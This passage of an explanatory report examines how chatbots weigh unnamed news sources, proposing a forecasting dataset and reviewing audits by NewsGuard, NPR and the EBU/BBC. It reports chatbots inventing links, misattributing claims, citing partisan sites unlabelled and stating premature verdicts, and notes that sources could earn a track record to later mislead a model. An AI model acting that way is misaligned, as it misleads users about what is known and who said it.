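A model can also record its judgment of a source before it considers the claim. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a small model advice from two other models, one of which had always been right in five earlier rounds and one always wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the small model answered 86.5% of a set of mathematics problems correctly. When the researchers reversed the advisers, so that the one with the good record was now wrong, accuracy fell only to 81.1%. This means the model was mostly judging the current arguments and ignoring the track records.

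The researchers then split the task into two steps. In the first, they gave the model only the earlier rounds and rewarded it for naming the reliable adviser. In the second, they gave it the new problem, the advisers' advice and its own summary of the advisers. Accuracy rose to 100%. When they added the same reward without splitting the task, accuracy fell to 75.7%, because the model picked its "reliable adviser" from clues in the current advice.

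This set-up is easier than news, because one adviser was always reliable and the model saw every adviser's record. The method also makes a model more vulnerable to an adviser who earns a good record and then becomes unreliable. When a two-step version of Gemini 3 Flash met such an adviser, its accuracy dropped by over 40%. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could exploit this, as a news source does by building up credibility in order to mislead people later.

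A news model could use the first step to estimate the record of the reporter and the outlet without seeing the new claim. It would have to read the story before assessing the source's access and motive, because both depend on what the source says. An official may have a strong motive to lie about a rival but none to lie about the budget. The model could still record these assessments, along with any signs of a common source, before giving a probability. Users could then see the reasons for its judgment, much as the recorded ratings in Robinson and colleagues' vigilance harness let them see why the model ignored some advice.

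Simply asking a model to assess its sources may achieve little. *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model judge how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers to a set of factual questions, and the model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### A proposed dataset of claims from unnamed sources

The first two methods could teach a model more about real leaks if somebody collected many with known outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that software can do much of this work. One language model drafted three questions from each of about 248,000 articles. Another rejected 60% of the drafts, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Further checks left 52,183 questions.

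However, their questions start from articles that report an outcome. This would miss many false leaks, since newspapers seldom write about a minister who didn't resign. A dataset for weighing sources should start from the original report and follow the claim forward. Each entry would hold the claim, the exact attribution line, the time of publication, any denial, and a deadline by which the claim should have come true. Reports that trace back to one story should share an entry, or the same rumour could end up in both the training and the test questions.

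The outcome should fall after the model's training cut-off, because otherwise the model may have learned it in training. A model's answer about its own cut-off is often wrong, so Chandak and colleagues tested theirs only on events after the month in which its developer released the weights. They used fixed monthly archives rather than web searches, since publishers update old articles and search rankings can reflect later events, and they withheld everything from the last month before the outcome. Questions can also contain clues to their own answers, and training on questions with those clues left in made the model worse at forecasting.

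*AlphaBet* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a forecasting agent scores best by reporting honest probabilities, assuming it has not already seen information that reveals the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids most of that risk by training on questions that are still open. Its model's forecasts improved over eight days of training, but claims from political leaks can take months to resolve.

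Deadlines can leak information too. Suppose newspapers report in January that 100 ministers will resign by December, and 33 eventually do. Researchers who collect the resolved claims in June might find 15 true ones and no false ones, because the other 85 ministers still have until December to resign. The Polymarket study avoided this problem in its test set by using only questions scheduled to close before the researchers built the dataset.

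Training also needs a way to decide what happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used a separate language model to rule on each question from later articles, without access to the forecasts, and discarded unclear cases. This works for an election result, but later articles about a leak may only repeat the original claim. The ruling should rest on a document, an official act or an admission by somebody who had denied the claim. People with different politics should check a sample of the rulings without seeing the outlet's name. They should rule separately on whether a reported plan existed and whether anyone carried it out.

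Unclear claims should stay in the dataset with the label "unresolved", because dropping them hides how uncertain the overall share of true claims is. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, 200 prove true, 400 prove false and 400 never resolve. A third of the resolved claims are true, but the share for all 1,000 could be anything from 20% to 60%.

The dataset should include many claims that help each party and many that hurt it, in many countries. The share of claims that prove true can differ between parties, because one government may plant more false stories than another. Existing collections are a poor starting point. *Future-as-Label* used only English-language news, and Chandak and colleagues note that the major prediction markets all overrepresent US politics. The archive that Chandak and colleagues used also lacks Reuters and the Associated Press, two agencies with strict rules on unnamed sources,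 because both block it.

Estimating how often each kind of attribution proves reliable requires many reports. If 60 of 100 reports with a certain kind of attribution prove true, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Narrowing the range to three percentage points either side takes about 1,000 reports, and each country or subject that needs its own estimate requires another 1,000 or so.

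### How the training could go wrong

If the famous newspapers in the dataset also have the most informative attribution lines, a model could score well by using only the outlet's name. It would then give too much credence to a vague story in a famous paper and too little to a small paper's story whose source has read the letter it describes. To check for this, testers could replace the outlet's name with that of a lesser-known outlet with a similar record, which should hardly change the model's estimate. Making the attribution line vaguer should still lower the estimate. Testers should also try the model on outlets that were absent from training, as Chandak and colleagues did. Hiding every name would remove useful information about accuracy, but the dataset could replace each name with the outlet's record on similar stories.

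Raters' political views can bias the labels they give to claims. Suppose 100 leaks damage one party and 100 damage another, and in each group 40 are clearly true, 40 are clearly false and 20 are debatable. Raters who dislike the first party might label all 20 debatable leaks against it true and all 20 against the second party false. They would then have labelled 60% of the first group true and 40% of the second. A model that learned these rates would look perfectly calibrated on a test labelled by the same raters.

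A model learns how often sources are right from claims that are later confirmed or refuted. It could then apply those rates to claims that are never settled, such as those about a minister's private views, without any evidence that the rates hold there. Claims settled years later, through court cases or released documents, could give some indication of whether they do. If these claims prove true much more or less often than claims settled quickly, the model's estimates for unresolved political stories need correcting.

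Sources may also adapt once they know what convinces the model. Of 300 claims from the scoring example, 100 have an attribution that shows how the source knows, and 60 of those are true. Of the other 200, 40 are true. If the sources behind 80 of the false claims in the second group learn to ask for the more convincing description, and their newspapers agree, the first group will have 60 true claims out of 180 and the second will have 40 out of 120. Both rates are then 33%, so the attribution no longer helps the model tell true claims from false ones.

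A model that still answers 60% and 20% would now have an average squared error of 0.272, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. Editors who check how a source knows what it claims would prevent some of this. The model's developers would also need to keep scoring it on new claims and retrain it when a description no longer signals a good source.

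## How chatbots pass sourced claims on to readers

A model can correctly estimate a 61% chance that a minister will resign and still mislead its user by writing "the minister will resign". It can also mislead by leaving out that the story came from an unnamed official, or by citing a website without mentioning who is behind it. Most users won't check the sources. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

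### Partisan sites that look like local news

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked seven chatbots election questions involving 12 partisan websites styled as local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer called a cited site partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, even if other links appeared below.

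The share ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the gap between Claude (50%) and Gemini (41.7%) is just two answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published much more often during the period, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots lean left.

Two of the publications covered Alaska's Senate race. The group American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. A voter who reads "according to The Alaska Navigator" can't tell that the source has a stake in the election.

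NewsGuard has a stake in these results too, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its analysts wrote the audit for Politico and chose the questions, so the 48.2% may not apply to election questions in general. But counting how often an answer cites a listed site takes little judgement, and NPR got a similar result from a different set of sites in October.

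Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 of NPR's test responses, about half. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who ran the Beacon, so it is close to a truly anonymous source. Chatbots can probably avoid such sites, since Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that Google's products did not promote them.

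### Foreign propaganda

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots did better than search engines. The testers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. They sent the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

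The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%), although their test was easier because a page failed only if all its relevant links gave false information.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers marked as failures still offered useful context and links.

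In one of the errors in this test, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published the claim, which came from a video impersonating it. Every story in the test was false, so the test can't show how chatbots treat a true leak.

### Earlier audits

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether chatbots could identify the source of a passage. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three results. The tools seldom declined to answer when they couldn't do so accurately, and paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers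 than free ones. The tools also invented links and cited syndicated copies instead of the original, which can make one report look like two.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters judged 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Of the answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant quoting errors.

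Some of the mistakes would be serious in an answer about a leak:

- Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact.
- Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to" the broadcaster he had not.
- Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for a claim about Musk. The page credited "some media outlets" and pointed to a newspaper article behind a paywall, so users couldn't find out who had first made the claim.

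Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant had them in more than 24%. The wording of the test questions may explain part of this gap. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often only named the broadcaster, for instance by writing "according to CBC News" above links to other sites.

The broadcasters aren't neutral either, since they want regulators to consider making their own content more prominent. The study's answers date from May and June 2025, when ChatGPT still ran on GPT-4o. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the study in July 2026.

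Audits can give very different failure rates because they count different things. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error.

The rates also depend on how often a chatbot refuses to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, according to the EBU's report, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. If the chatbots would also have been wrong 26% of the time on the questions they first declined,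 about half of the increase came from answering more questions and half from answering less accurately.

### What the published rules ask for

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the early-2025 version, says models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists rules to take an objective point of view, express uncertainty and not lie. OpenAI says users and developers can override most of the document. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company to shaping answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or time spent on the site.

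A chatbot that followed these rules wouldn't present a 61% chance as a certainty. But the rules don't cover how much weight to give an unnamed official's word, or whether an answer should mention who owns a website. Another rule on the list, to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, suits the question of whether the minister should resign, but is less useful for whether the minister will resign, because that question has a right answer.

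The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the EBU published with their study, is more specific about sources. Under its criteria, assistants should support every key claim with a source, attribute opinions accurately and convey how much certainty a statement deserves. Its list of faults includes misusing partisan sources and crediting syndicated stories to the wrong outlet. It also counts refusing a legitimate news question as a fault, so a chatbot can't meet the standard by avoiding contested stories.

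### Writing the resignation answer

For a claim from an unnamed source, an answer should include who reported it, how they describe the source, who denies it, who would gain from it, whether other reports are independent, and how likely it is to be true. This takes only a few sentences.

Suppose that only one newspaper has the resignation story, and that it describes its source as an ally of the minister's rival. With a prior of 20% and a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the model's estimate is 27%:

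> The minister probably won't resign this month. One newspaper reports that the minister will, citing an unnamed ally of the minister's main rival. The rival would benefit from this story even if it were false. No other outlet has reported it independently, and the minister's office denies it. I'd put the chance of a resignation at about 27%, up from 20% before the report.

If three outlets cite unnamed officials who may or may not be the same person, the estimate is 61%:

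> I think there's about a 61% chance that the minister will resign this month, but nobody has confirmed it. Three outlets report that it will happen. Each cites an unnamed government official without explaining how the official knows, and all three may have spoken to the same person. Some people in the party want the minister out and would gain from the story. The minister's office denies it, but would probably do so even if it were true.

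If the three reports are clearly independent, it is 94%:

> I'd put the chance that the minister will resign this month at about 94%. Three outlets report it, citing unnamed officials in three different departments, and each story explains separately how its official found out. Any one of these officials might want the minister gone, but all three would have to be wrong for the reports to be false. The minister's office denies it, but it probably would in any case.

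The next morning, one of the three outlets publishes a correction. It had no official of its own and was repeating the newspaper's story. That leaves two independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, or 16 together, which raises the prior of 20% to 80% instead of 94%. If the user asks again, the chatbot should give the old estimate, the new one and the reason for the change:

> Yesterday I put the chance at about 94%. One of the three outlets has since said that it was repeating the newspaper's story and had no source of its own, so there are only two independent reports. The minister's office still denies the story. I now put the chance at about 80%.

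If a chatbot says only that an outlet "corrected its resignation story", a user might think the outlet had withdrawn the claim. Users who don't ask again won't learn that a figure they were given has since changed. A newspaper can add a correction to its article, but a chatbot's answer may already be circulating as a screenshot.

The exact percentages are there to show the arithmetic. A chatbot could round them to 25%, 60% and 95%, which would add at most 0.0004 to the expected squared error.

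### Should the answer give a number?

A chatbot could leave out the probability and report only who said what, as newspapers do. It would avoid claiming more precision than it has and let readers make up their own minds. But readers start from very different views of unnamed sources.

Gottfried and Walker (2020), in *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 10,300 American adults. Two-thirds (67%) thought journalists should use such sources only in special cases, 15% thought it was always acceptable, and 18% thought it never was. The parties differed sharply:

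| | Democrats and leaners | Republicans and leaners |
|---|---|---|
| Always acceptable | 22% | 8% |
| Never acceptable | 8% | 29% |
| Greatly affects whether they find a story credible | 13% | 31% |

Among people who thought unnamed sources were never acceptable, 49% said that an unnamed source greatly affected whether they found a story credible, compared with 15% of those who accepted such sources in special cases.

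Pew ran the survey in early 2020, when President Donald Trump was attacking newspapers over their anonymous sources, so the gap between the parties might be different under another president. The survey also measured what people say about such stories in general, not how much a particular story influences them.

Still, the same sentence about "three unnamed officials" could leave one reader thinking there is a 20% chance that the minister will leave office, as if nobody had reported anything, and another almost certain of it. If the chatbot gives a probability, both readers at least know what the model concluded, and somebody can check the model's record later, which is impossible with a phrase like "reports suggest".

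The argument against giving readers a percentage is that they may trust it too much. The Georgian broadcaster in the EBU study complained that chatbots' polished, confident answers already create an "illusion of reliability", and a percentage could add to it. The percentage may also be poorly calibrated. After Damani and colleagues' training, the average calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still 21 points. With an error of that size, the correct figure for a claim rated 61% could be as low as 40% or as high as 82%.

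Before letting a chatbot state percentages about new claims of this kind, a developer should therefore test it on past ones whose outcomes are now known. Until then, it is more honest to say "somewhat more likely than not" than "61%". Either way, the chatbot should keep the attribution in its answer, because a reader with more information about the minister than the model has can use it to reach a better estimate. The chatbot should give the same estimate whatever the reader's politics, but it can adapt the explanation. For example, a reader who distrusts all unnamed sources may want to know what the newspaper's editors check before they quote one. In a Pew survey, only 42% of Americans said that news outlets do well at explaining how they find their sources.

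### False balance and premature verdicts

An answer has false balance if it presents two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. "Three outlets say the minister will resign, but the minister's office denies it" is accurate, yet it could leave a reader thinking the chance of a resignation is 50% when the evidence supports 94%. The opposite mistake is a premature verdict, such as "the minister is resigning" when the evidence supports only a 61% chance.

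The squared-error formula used in training also shows when each mistake matters most. If the model's estimate is right, these are the errors added by an answer that leaves the reader at 50% or at 100%:

| Model's estimate | Reader left at 50% | Reader left at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.053 | 0.533 |
| 61% | 0.012 | 0.152 |
| 94% | 0.194 | 0.004 |

At 61%, a balanced answer does little harm and a verdict does a lot, but at 94% the reverse is true. Always giving both sides equal weight, or always giving a clear answer, will therefore be wrong for many stories.

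In the EBU study, premature verdicts from chatbots were easy to find. When the Spanish broadcaster RTVE asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT answered that he was "not only starting a trade war" but had already escalated it. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had offered an explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

A chatbot can also be too quick to deny a claim. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space, and suggested the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two had in fact spent nine months on a space station instead of the planned eight days. A chatbot that treats unfamiliar claims this way could dismiss a true leak just because it is new.

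### Official denials and leaks

An answer can give prominence to the minister's office by opening with its denial and calling the story "unconfirmed". This looks cautious, and it fits many models' preference for government sources. Similar caution works well against foreign propaganda, especially when fact-checkers have already addressed the story. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no fact-checker had addressed.

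A leak published this morning won't have a fact-check yet, whether it is true or false. A chatbot that dismissed leaks for lacking one would have dismissed the Washington Post's 2005 report of secret CIA prisons. Official sources can also mislead by omission. When a Belgian broadcaster asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. Its answer left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office.

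Being open to leaks is risky, since anybody can publish a story and call it news. A chatbot whose only rule was "take unofficial sources seriously" would have to take the Kalamazoo Beacon seriously too. But a chatbot can give weight to leaks printed by a newspaper, which takes responsibility for them, without trusting the Beacon, for which nobody is known to take responsibility.

A chatbot should quote a denial exactly. If a newspaper reports that a minister is resigning, "the minister is not resigning" contradicts the story, but "the minister has no plans to resign" could be true on Monday even if the minister resigns on Thursday.
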